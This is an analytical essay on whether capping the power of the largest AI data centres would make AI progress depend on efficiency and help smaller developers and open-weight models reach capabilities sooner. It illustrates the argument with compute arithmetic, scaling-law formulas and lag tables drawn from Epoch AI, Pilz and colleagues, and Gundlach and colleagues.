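# Whether efficiency-led AI progress under a power cap speeds the spread of AI capabilities

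## What would it mean for AI progress to come from efficiency under a power cap?

Companies train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centres that power up to hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. So far they have made their models more capable both by building larger clusters of chips and by getting more out of each unit of computing. A power cap, meaning a limit on the electricity available to the largest clusters, would prevent most of the growth in cluster size. The limit could come from the grid, from a shortage of equipment such as gas turbines, or from a rule. Progress would then have to be efficiency-led, through better training methods, ways of running models that use less computing, and chips that do more work per watt.

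People disagree about how efficiency-led progress would affect proliferation, the growth in the number and variety of actors who can train, obtain or run a model with a given capability. Some expect faster spread, because a small developer can copy a better method far more easily than it can build a giant data centre. Others reply that the largest developers can apply the same method to many times more chips and so keep their lead.

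The claim is that if a power cap limits the growth of the largest clusters and progress continues through efficiency, more actors will have a given capability, and have it sooner, than if the clusters had kept growing. Capabilities spread in either case. Evidence that models are getting cheaper is therefore not enough to establish the claim, because they are already getting cheaper while clusters grow fast.

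### Compute, and who has it

During training, chips adjust a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) using an enormous body of text. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and call the total the model's training compute. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts recent frontier models at around 10^26 operations. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. One chatbot response takes about 10^14 operations, a trillionth of the training compute, but ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users by June 2026. Companies also use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run.

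Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes algorithmic progress as improvements in algorithms, data and training techniques that let a model reach the same capability with less computation. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If this year's methods need a third of the operations that last year's needed, a run of 10^26 operations today counts as 3 × 10^26 operations with last year's methods.

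A frontier developer is one of the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models with the most compute. A follower has much less compute and reaches the same capability later. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, outsiders can download and run on their own machines. Users of a closed model must send their requests to the developer's servers. Many followers publish their weights, but a follower can also keep its model closed, and a very large company can release an open-weight model.

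### From megawatts to capability

A watt is one joule of energy per second, so two multiplications lead from a site's power to its computing, and a third brings in the methods:

compute = power × operations per joule × running time

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

A cap fixes only the first factor. In practice it also nearly fixes the number of chips. Epoch AI finds that the power needed for frontier training has grown mainly because more chips are used, while the power draw of each chip rises by only a few percent a year. Operations per joule can still improve under a cap. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports an improvement of roughly 40% a year, and Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found the same rate for leading AI chips. Newer data on whole sites show a similar rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record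 for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies about 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year.

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, can serve as a worked example. Epoch AI projected that it would reach the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit, by July 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its power at 946 megawatts (MW). One H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at its peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic, so the site performs roughly 2.3 × 10^12 operations per joule. At the same efficiency, a site fixed at 1 gigawatt (GW) would hold about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

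| Years after the cap | H100-equivalents at 1 GW | Compute, capped (start = 1) | Effective compute, capped | Effective compute, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 million | 1.4 | 4.2 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.2 million | 2.7 | 74 | 950 |
| 5 | 6.3 million | 5.4 | 1,300 | 92,000 |

The last column assumes that the site's compute keeps doubling every seven months. Both effective-compute columns assume that algorithms improve threefold a year. That is the low end of the three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which range from roughly threefold to fourfold.

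On these assumptions, a capped site takes three years to reach the effective compute that an uncapped site reaches in a little under two. Better algorithms account for just under half of the doublings in effective compute without a cap and about three quarters with one.

The example is too favorable to the capped site in one respect, because the 40% annual gain comes from new chips, which the operator has to buy. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) uses a building cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, most of it for computing hardware. An operator that cannot afford to replace its chips gets no increase in operations per joule.

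In other respects, operations per joule understates what is possible. A cap at the electricity meter would cover cooling as well as computing, and Epoch AI assumes by default that a facility's peak draw is 1.2 to 1.4 times that of its computing hardware, which leaves some room for savings. Chips also lose output while they wait for memory, networks or scheduling. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this makes sustained output more important than peak speed. The effect can be large in inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

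A gigawatt is also a lot of power for a single training run. Assuming a run gets a third of the peak rate, the site in the example would complete 10^26 operations in about a day and a half, or three days in the more precise 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models is growing fivefold a year. At that pace, it would take about three years for a run to need the whole site for a hundred days. A cap at today's level would therefore limit experiments and the number of users a company can serve before it limited the size of the largest model.

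### How far power binds today

Electricity has not yet stopped the largest sites from growing. In November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle led Epoch AI's ranking with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware, ahead of Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene (824 MW). For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The site estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

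Uptime Institute is more pessimistic about the wider field. Its *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and that half of those will reach their projected power, so only a quarter of the planned power will come into use. Proposals can also fail for lack of money or customers, but Ostrovsky identifies grid connection points as the bottleneck that has pushed AI companies towards generating their own power, mostly from natural gas. Chip makers have adapted their marketing to power limits. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA touts Blackwell's AI efficiency gains in racks*, reports that Nvidia now presents its chips in terms of output under a fixed power budget, though the efficiency figures are the company's own.

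Efficiency gains have not reduced demand for power. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* finds that the energy needed per AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. Data centres still used 17% more electricity in 2025, because more people are using AI and energy-intensive uses such as agents are spreading. Efficiency and power use have been growing together, and under a cap, efficiency would for the first time have to grow without power use growing too.

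The best argument against treating power as a cap is in Epoch AI's December 2025 essay. The chips in a frontier data centre cost roughly ten times as much as the power, so a company that can afford the chips can also pay a premium for electricity. It can buy small gas turbines, which in some cases cost over 50% more than standard ones but arrive in 18 to 24 months instead of 36 to 48. It can also agree to use less power when demand on the grid is highest. One study in the essay finds that if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25% in this way, the existing US grid could supply another 76 GW. Epoch AI concludes that power will add months, not years, to construction times.

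Parts of this case are untested. Epoch AI acknowledges that the 76 GW may be too optimistic, and nobody has yet operated such flexibility at close to that scale. A single training run could also need 4 to 16 GW by 2030 if trends continue, while the largest US power plant generates around 7 GW. Developers could split a run across sites, and Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run spread over a dozen of them. On the evidence of 2026, power causes delays and extra cost and sometimes limits a particular site, but it does not yet cap any frontier developer's total across all sites.

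Discussions of "the power bottleneck" tend to run together three conditions with quite different consequences:

- Under a hard cap, power stays flat and a site's compute grows only as fast as chips improve, about 1.4 times a year.
- Under slower growth, power still rises. If it doubled every twenty months instead of every ten, compute would grow about 2.1 times a year, against 3.3 times on the present trend.
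- Under dearer power, nothing limits quantity. With chips at ten times the cost of power, a tripling of the power price raises the combined bill by about 18%, which a well-funded company can absorb.

Only the first makes progress efficiency-led in the full sense. The third, which is closest to Epoch AI's description, hardly changes the race.

### Whom a cap would bind

A hard cap on the largest sites would not directly affect most developers. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents as efficient as Colossus 2 draws about 9 MW, less than a hundredth of what a leading site draws and far below the 100 MW at which Uptime Institute starts to class a data centre as giant. A shortage might still affect small developers indirectly, since many of them rent chips, and rents would rise if the large companies bid for the remaining capacity.

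The cap would also affect the two leading countries differently, because power is hard to get in the United States, while China is short of chips. After touring AI sites, the technology analyst Rui Ma said that people in China treat the energy supply as a given (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW. That is 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do about 40% as much work per joule.

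Volume is the larger problem. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that advanced AI chips need, will be 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold, so the gap in total computing power produced would shrink only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping US export controls on chips, expects China's shortage to get worse as demand grows. It also calculates that if the United States allowed three million Nvidia H200 chips to be exported to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China's own industry could produce until 2028 or 2029.

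This matters for the claim because several prominent followers, including DeepSeek, are Chinese. A cap on American power would slow the leaders while China's chip supply kept growing at its own pace. The gap between leaders and followers could then shrink even if no efficiency gains spread between them, and an observer could easily credit efficiency for this.

### What has to hold, and what counts as faster spread

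The argument from a power cap to faster proliferation depends on four conditions:

1. Efficiency keeps improving when the largest clusters stop growing, even though researchers need compute to find and test new methods.
2. Followers get the gains, by reading about them, rediscovering them or learning from the leaders' models, and the gains work at a follower's scale.
3. Followers and their users can afford to run the resulting models.
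4. The leaders do not use the same gains to pull further ahead.

These conditions affect different outcomes. The *date of access* is the day smaller actors first get a capability. The *lag* is the time between the capability first appearing in a frontier model and appearing in a follower's or open-weight model. The *number of actors* is how many people or organisations can use it.

The first two can diverge, as some invented dates show. Suppose that without a cap, a frontier model first does some task in January 2028 and an open-weight model does it in January 2029, a lag of twelve months. With the cap, the frontier model does it in January 2029 and the open-weight model in July 2029. The lag has halved, but smaller actors have waited six months longer. A shorter lag is therefore weak evidence for the claim. The cap also delays the leaders, so followers who learn from the leaders' models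 will have less to learn from. Access would come earlier only if the cap brought followers efficiency gains that they would otherwise have had later or not at all, and if those gains outweighed that loss.

The number of actors can change independently of both. If the open-weight model of July 2029 needs a rack of data-centre chips, its users will mostly be companies, universities and governments, or people who rent from them. If it runs on a good laptop, millions of people will have the capability from the same release date.

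## Who gains when the same capability needs less compute?

A method that halves the compute a capability needs helps developers of every size. A small developer can train a model it could not train before, and a large one can use the saved compute to train a model better than any that exists. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how these two effects interact. The model has no power cap, but adding one takes a single equation.

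### One improvement, two effects

The model adapts an earlier one about data. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) examined the intuition that if machine learning needed less data, companies with little data could compete with companies that had a lot. They write a system's performance as a function f of the amount of training data d, and assume that more data always improves performance, but with diminishing returns past some point. A gain in data efficiency makes the system perform as if it had more data, so f(d) becomes f(g(d)), where g(d) is larger than d.

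A given level of performance now takes less data, so more actors can reach it. Tucker and colleagues call this the access effect. A given amount of data also yields higher performance, which they call the performance effect. This performance effect applies to the largest companies' datasets as much as to anyone else's.

Who gains more depends on the form of g. Efficiency might add a fixed amount of data, so that performance becomes f(d + k). Tucker and colleagues suggest this form for transfer learning, where a system carries over what it has learned from other data. Or efficiency might multiply the data, giving f(a × d). Suppose one developer has a thousand examples and another has a million. Adding the equivalent of 100,000 examples to each narrows the gap in effective data from a thousandfold to about elevenfold. Multiplying both by ten leaves it at a thousandfold. Effective compute, as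 defined earlier, takes the multiplying form. An open-weight model that others build on is closer to the adding form, because it gives every developer the same head start, which helps a small developer a great deal and a frontier developer very little.

Pilz and colleagues put money in the place of data. A developer invests i dollars in training compute, the hardware of the day converts the dollars into operations, and the methods of the day convert the operations into performance:

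performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is hardware price performance (operations per dollar) and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, both of which improve over time. On a graph with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, this progress shifts the whole curve. The horizontal shift is the access effect, where the same performance costs less, and the vertical shift is the performance effect, where the same investment buys more performance. Both effects come from the same shift in the curve, so the access effect always comes with the performance effect, except where the curve is flat.

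The cost of training a model to a given capability can fall sharply within a few years. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

### Three actors and Capability X

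To show how the two effects combine, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large compute investor (here called a frontier developer), a secondary actor with a moderate budget, such as a small AI company, and an individual with very little compute. All three want Capability X, which a model acquires once its performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can train such a model. The frontier developer can after one round of efficiency gains, the secondary actor after two, and the individual after three.

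By the time a secondary actor reaches Capability X, the frontier developer has reached a more advanced Capability Y, as Heim and Pilz describe in their summary, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Efficiency gains therefore give everyone access to X sooner but don't change the order in which they get it.

In *DeepSeek: What the Headlines Miss*, Heim and Huang apply the same reasoning to a real follower, DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips. They argue that the methods that let DeepSeek reach a known capability with less compute would probably let other companies build more powerful systems on larger clusters. They disagree with the many commentators who took DeepSeek's training run as a sign that large clusters mattered less than people had thought.

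The actors with the most compute don't always reach a capability first. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. When a capability comes from a specialised model like this, many actors may have enough compute to develop it from the start, and differences in compute do little to predict who gets there first.

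### What widens or narrows the lead

The example assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that all actors get the same efficiency gains, and that nobody can use a model they did not train themselves. Pilz and colleagues state these assumptions and then relax them.

Spending has risen. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, about twenty times as much as GPT-3. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is now growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A developer in this position gains both from the rise in the curve and from moving right along it. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to pull further ahead for as long as they can keep increasing their spending.

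Developers probably don't have equal access to efficiency gains either. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. When developers don't publish new methods, the methods spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that technology specific to particular developers makes the compute needed for a given capability vary by a factor of up to 61. Some frontier developers also design their own chips, which they can use earlier and at lower cost than outsiders can.

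The third assumption fails whenever a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. Anyone who can run the model then has its capabilities without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues stress that publication is irreversible. A developer that only sells access to its model can still refuse a customer or add a safeguard later. Stealing the weights would also avoid the cost of training, though Pilz and colleagues expect theft mainly from sophisticated actors such as states.

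The lead can also shrink because performance has reached a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader that doubles its effective compute today gets no useful improvement, while followers can still catch up. On this flat part of the curve, the access effect continues but the performance effect has stopped. Even without a ceiling, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns to compute will eventually have much the same result.

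But a system can keep becoming more useful as its score nears the ceiling. As Tucker and colleagues point out, a system that performs a task correctly with probability p completes, on average, p/(1 − p) tasks before its first error. That is 99 tasks at 99% reliability and 999 at 99.9%, and a further 0.09 percentage points raises the number about tenfold again. In work where one mistake spoils everything done before it, a leader near the ceiling may still be gaining more than a follower who improves by ten points from a lower score.

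Both papers also discuss winner-takes-all markets. A leader can build its model into products that people already use, as Google did with its early chatbot Bard, and keep its customers after others have matched the model. Tucker and colleagues add that large companies gain more from the same improvement, because a system that raises user engagement by 5% is worth more to a company with more users. In trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a slight advantage can win most of the reward. These are good reasons to expect large developers to stay rich, but they have little bearing on proliferation, because a follower with no customers still has the capability, and so does anyone it shares the model with.

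### Adding a power cap

The first of the three assumptions, constant investment, is badly wrong today. A power cap would bring it much closer to the truth, because the leaders' physical compute would grow only as fast as their chips improved.

The effect on dates is easy to calculate. Let C be an actor's physical compute today, as a multiple of the frontier developer's. Let c be the factor by which that compute grows each year and s the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year. After t years the actor's effective compute is C × (s × c)^t. If a capability needs effective compute E*, the actor reaches it when the two are equal, which gives

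t = ln(E*/C) / ln(s × c)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The frontier developer has C = 1. The follower has a tenth as much, C = 0.1, and its physical compute does not grow. The capability needs twelve times the frontier developer's present effective compute, so E* = 12. Efficiency improves threefold a year, the low end of the published estimates. Without a cap, the frontier developer's compute grows fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range of four- to sixfold annual growth in the training compute of frontier language models since 2020. With a cap, it grows 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which chips become more energy-efficient.

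| Case | s | Frontier c | Frontier reaches E* (years) | Follower reaches E* (years) | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No cap | 3 | 4 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| B. Cap | 3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| C. Cap, faster efficiency gains | 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| D. Cap, slower efficiency gains | 2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 4.5 |

(The lags come from unrounded dates.)

In Case A, the frontier developer's effective compute grows by 3 × 4 = 12 times a year, so it reaches the capability in exactly one year. The follower needs a 120-fold increase from efficiency alone. Threefold annual gains give a factor of 81 after four years and 243 after five, so the follower takes between four and five years.

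In case B, the cap delays the frontier developer by about nine months but does not delay the follower. The lag between them shrinks by the same nine months, although no one gets the capability any earlier.

The cap also leaves less time to prepare. Heim and Pilz define the "critical period" as the time between a frontier developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to many others, during which governments can build defences. In case B, the follower reaches the capability on the same day as before, but governments are warned nine months later.

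The follower still does not catch up under the cap. When it reaches E* in case B, the frontier developer has about 43 times as much effective compute, up from ten times at the start, because the frontier developer's chips have kept improving and the follower's have not. Without the cap, the ratio would be about 4,200. The cap therefore matters a great deal if the concern is the leaders' advantage, which the date of access does not measure.

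People who expect a cap to speed the spread of capabilities have case C in mind. Efficiency improves fourfold a year instead of threefold, and the follower reaches the capability eleven months earlier than in case A. This gain comes entirely from the rise in s, which would give the follower the same date without a cap. The cap therefore speeds up the follower only if it caused the rise, for instance by pushing researchers to look harder for savings. The frontier developer's date is still later than in case A, and efficiency would have to improve more than eightfold a year to prevent that delay.

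In case D the cap slows the search for better methods, perhaps because researchers have less compute for experiments. The follower waits two and a half years longer than without the cap, and the lag grows by more than a year. s changes by the same amount in cases C and D, in opposite directions, but the follower loses nearly three times as much time in D as it gains in C. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should therefore expect a cap to delay followers on average.

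The number of actors also changes with s. In case A, the follower arrives about 4.4 years from the start. At that point, with threefold gains, any developer with at least a tenth of the frontier developer's original compute can train a model with the capability. Fourfold gains lower that threshold to 3%, while twofold gains raise it to 59%, and few developers would have that much compute.

### Sharing and release

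Followers can get a capability earlier if efficiency improves faster or if existing gains reach more developers. Suppose the follower does not know the leaders' best methods and needs three times as much compute for the same result. When efficiency improves threefold a year, this delays the follower by exactly one year, so in cases A and B it would reach the capability after 5.4 years instead of 4.4. If the leaders published their methods, the follower would avoid this delay.

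A power cap seems unlikely to make developers publish their methods. Pilz and colleagues attribute the growing secrecy partly to the commercial value of new methods. Under a cap, a developer could no longer outspend its rivals on larger clusters, so its methods would be a bigger part of its remaining advantage and it would have reason to guard them more closely.

Released weights would have a much larger effect. Suppose the frontier developer, or a rival at the same level, publishes a model's weights six months after first reaching the capability. The follower then has it after 1.5 years without a cap and after 2.2 years with one. Both are far sooner than 4.4 years, but the cap still delays access because the model is built later. A cap would speed up access through released weights only if it led to releases that would not otherwise have happened.

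### What the calculation leaves out

The lags in the table are much longer than those observed in practice, so followers are evidently doing more than waiting for better algorithms to run on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists findings that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months and that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) states that open-weight models often match expensive proprietary ones in less than a year.

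Followers' compute grows. If the follower gained 40% more compute a year just by replacing its chips, it would reach E* after 3.3 years instead of 4.4, with or without a cap on the leaders. Many followers' compute grows faster than that.

Once followers' compute also grows, a cap's effect on the lag depends a good deal on whom it binds. If leader and follower grow at the same rate and the follower always has a tenth of the compute, the lag is ln(10) / ln(s × c). With both growing fourfold a year and s = 3, that is eleven months. If a cap then holds both to 1.4-fold growth a year, the lag rises to nineteen months, because the follower covers the same tenfold distance more slowly. A cap shortens the lag, as in case B, when it slows the leaders but not the followers. A limit on only the largest sites would do that. A general shortage of electricity or a rule that applied to every data centre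 might not.

A cap could also change how fast followers grow. Chips that the largest companies have no power for might go to smaller buyers at lower prices, and followers would then reach a given capability sooner even if s stayed the same. This is the one plausible way a cap could speed up access without any change in research, sharing or releases. The effect would have to outweigh any rise in the rents that followers pay, and we cannot tell from the model whether it would.

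Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, is also missing. Much like a release of weights, it makes the date a follower reaches a capability depend on when the leader does, so any delay at the frontier would also delay a follower that relies on it.

The calculation also assumes the same s for everyone. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes innovations that help at any scale from those that help disproportionately at high compute. If most gains come from the second kind, a follower's s is lower than a leader's, and fast progress at the frontier brings the follower's date forward by less than calculated.

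Finally, the table may exaggerate how soon a cap would slow the frontier. It assumes that training compute can grow no faster than the site's total compute, but a frontier developer could for some time give training runs a larger share of a fixed total. The developer could then reach E* = 12 in about a year despite the cap, and the lag would stay at 3.4 years. This would leave less compute for experiments. If that slowed discovery, the cap's first effect would be a lower s, which delays the follower more than the leader.

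## Does a lead in compute keep its value?

In the capped example above, the frontier developer still had about 43 times the follower's effective compute on the day the follower reached the capability. The value of that lead depends on how much the extra compute improves performance. If each further tenfold increase improves it less than the one before, a follower can fall further behind in compute and still come closer in performance. Gundlach and colleagues argue that language models have these diminishing returns, and that "meek" models, which developers train or run on a small fixed budget, will end up performing close to the best ones.

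### A gap that opens and then closes

Their argument uses training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a developer who divides compute in the best way between a larger model and more data, Gundlach and colleagues use the formula

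L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is training compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is loss that no amount of compute removes, because human text is partly unpredictable. The other term, the reducible loss, shrinks slowly. Halving it takes about 90 times as much compute.

Now take two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. Hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The follower never spends more than $1,000, so its effective compute grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year. The leader also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the 1.7 and leaves

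gap(t) = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

where 0.85 is the reducible loss that both developers start with.

Each year, the follower's reducible loss falls by 19% and the leader's by 34%. The gap opens at first because the leader's loss falls faster. After a few years the leader has little reducible loss left, the follower's keeps falling, and the gap closes. It is widest when both losses are falling at the same speed:

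ln(3.92) × 3.92^(−0.155t) = ln(14) × 14^(−0.155t)

Dividing through gives 3.57^(0.155t) = ln(14) / ln(3.92) = 1.93, and therefore

t = ln(1.93) / (0.155 × ln(3.57)) ≈ 3.3 years

| Years | Leader's budget | Loss gap | Tokens needed to tell the models apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 22 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 13 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 30 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 220 |

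When the gap is widest, the leader's model typically gives the right next token about 22% more probability than the follower's does. After ten years it gives 9% more, although the leader is by then spending 340,000 times as much.

The last column uses another formula from the paper to estimate how much ordinary text an ideal observer needs to tell, with a 5% chance of error, which model predicts better. Gundlach and colleagues interpret the rising count as a sign that the models become hard to distinguish. People are far from ideal observers, so they would need more text. Still, 220 tokens is only a long paragraph, and the paper notes that an observer would need less text if it were specialised.

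The budget in the last row is roughly the yearly output of the world economy, so the leader's spending could not follow this trend for twenty years. In an appendix, the paper considers a case where growth in investment slows or ends after five years, for instance because of energy limits, and the loss gap hardly changes. By the formula, a complete stop after five years makes the gap at year ten 0.064 instead of 0.088. As in case B of the last section, the gap shrinks only because the leader's model is worse than it would otherwise have been.

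### How firm is the timing?

The time until the gap is widest depends heavily on the exponent. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) derive 0.155 from the fit published in the 2022 Chinchilla study, and 0.178 from a later refit meant to correct minor errors. With 0.178, the gap is widest after 2.9 years. An older study by Kaplan and colleagues found 0.057, which would make it widest after about nine years.

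Pearce and Song explain most of the disagreement. Kaplan's team left out the parameters that store a model's vocabulary, studied fairly small models and fitted a curve without a minimum loss above zero. When Pearce and Song applied the same choices to the Chinchilla results, they got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, close to Kaplan's. The earlier dates are therefore better supported. Murray's *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems* puts the peak at roughly five years, but the formula does not give that result with the paper's own values.

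Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) adds another exponent to the Chinchilla version, and at frontier levels of compute the two versions differ a hundredfold on the best ratio of training data to parameters. Loss would still fall towards a floor, so the gap would still close, but the exact year is uncertain.

### Mixed evidence from benchmarks

Few people care about loss itself, so Gundlach and colleagues translate it into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Scores follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the leader and follower start with similar scores, separate, and then converge near the top. When a task needs several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer.

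They also consider a user who only needs to run a model, not train one. At a fixed price per token, the size of model this user can run grows about ninefold a year. Training a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times the compute, so the gap between this user and the best model closes much faster than the gap between developers. It can close completely once the user can afford to run the best model, provided someone else has trained that model and made it available.

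The data fit the second model better than the first. On a harder version of MMLU, the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly caught up with the best models at any price. Gundlach and colleagues also compared models by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training compute. In that comparison the gap seemed constant or even growing, and they call the result inconclusive. The widest gap in scores came in 2023–24, while their training model predicts a peak around 2027 for models with 7 billion parameters. A later summary, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), still describes the price data as suggestive but sparse.

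The price data only weakly support the claim that small developers catch up, because they show what a customer can buy, often from a large company. Exam scores also have a ceiling, so strong models would score close together even if one were far more capable than the rest.

### Meek and mighty metrics

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), Gundlach, Lynch, Thompson, Alex Fogelson and Zachary Brown keep the earlier result when progress is measured by loss, but show that other measures of the same progress give the opposite result.

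Take any measure of performance P that changes smoothly with training compute and never falls as compute grows. Both developers start from C₀. The follower's effective compute grows by a factor a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b. The measure is meek if

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

for every starting point and every pair of growth rates above 1. Otherwise it is mighty. On a mighty measure the leader keeps an advantage forever, though the advantage need not grow.

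If a score never falls as compute grows and has an upper limit, it is meek, meaning that the difference between the two developers' scores vanishes as their compute grows without end. This happens because both scores approach the same highest value. The same argument applies to loss once its sign is reversed, because loss has a floor.

A measure with no upper limit can also be meek, but only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The theorem adds a technical condition that excludes erratic growth.) The boundary lies there because a gap measured by log log C never closes. The logarithm of the leader's compute grows in proportion to ln(b) and the follower's in proportion to ln(a), so their ratio settles at ln(b)/ln(a), or 1.93 with the growth rates used above. Taking logarithms again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference of 0.66.

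Very few useful measures grow that slowly. Going from 10^20 to 10^26 operations raises log log C by only 0.26. In practice, then, the question is whether a measure has a ceiling, and the same skill often has one measure with a ceiling and another without:

- Accuracy on a benchmark stops at 100% and is meek. The number of nines in a model's reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) has no limit. If errors on different tokens are independent, the error rate falls in proportion to reducible loss, and the number of nines rises in a straight line with log compute. That makes it mighty.
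- A player's win rate against a fixed opponent stops at 100%. Playing strength, in the standard model where a player of strength x beats one of strength y with probability x/(x + y), can rise indefinitely. Chess programs may keep getting stronger for a long time, but any cheap phone can already beat the world champion.
- The success rate on a fixed task stops at 100%. The time horizon, which the research organisation METR defines as the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, does not. As with the unbroken runs of tasks in the last section, cutting the error rate per step to a tenth makes it about ten times as long.

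*Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the example of two software engineers who use the same models. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in each batch. As accuracy nears 100%, this engineer gains less and less from a frontier model. The other wants to hand over the longest project the agent can finish with tolerable errors, and always gains from a better model.

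### A frozen tenfold lead

Both papers assume that the leader's compute keeps growing faster than the follower's. A hard cap could stop this. In the last section's case, both developers' compute grows at the same rate and the follower always has a tenth as much as the leader. With chips and algorithms improving as above, each developer's effective compute grows by a factor of 3.92 every year.

Neither paper works out this case, but their formulas apply to it given an estimate of how time horizon depends on compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods for every size. They found that the horizon grows roughly in proportion to compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute gives 2.8 times the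 horizon.

The table is calculated from these formulas, and none of the papers reports it. The follower starts at 10^25 effective operations with a time horizon of one hour, and the leader starts at 10^26.

| Measure | Start | 5 years, cap | 10 years, cap | 5 years, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gap | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| Leader's errors for every 100 of the follower's | 70 | 70 | 70 | 26 |
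| Follower's time horizon (hours) | 1 | 22 | 490 | 22 |
| Leader's time horizon (hours) | 2.8 | 63 | 1,400 | 1,140 |

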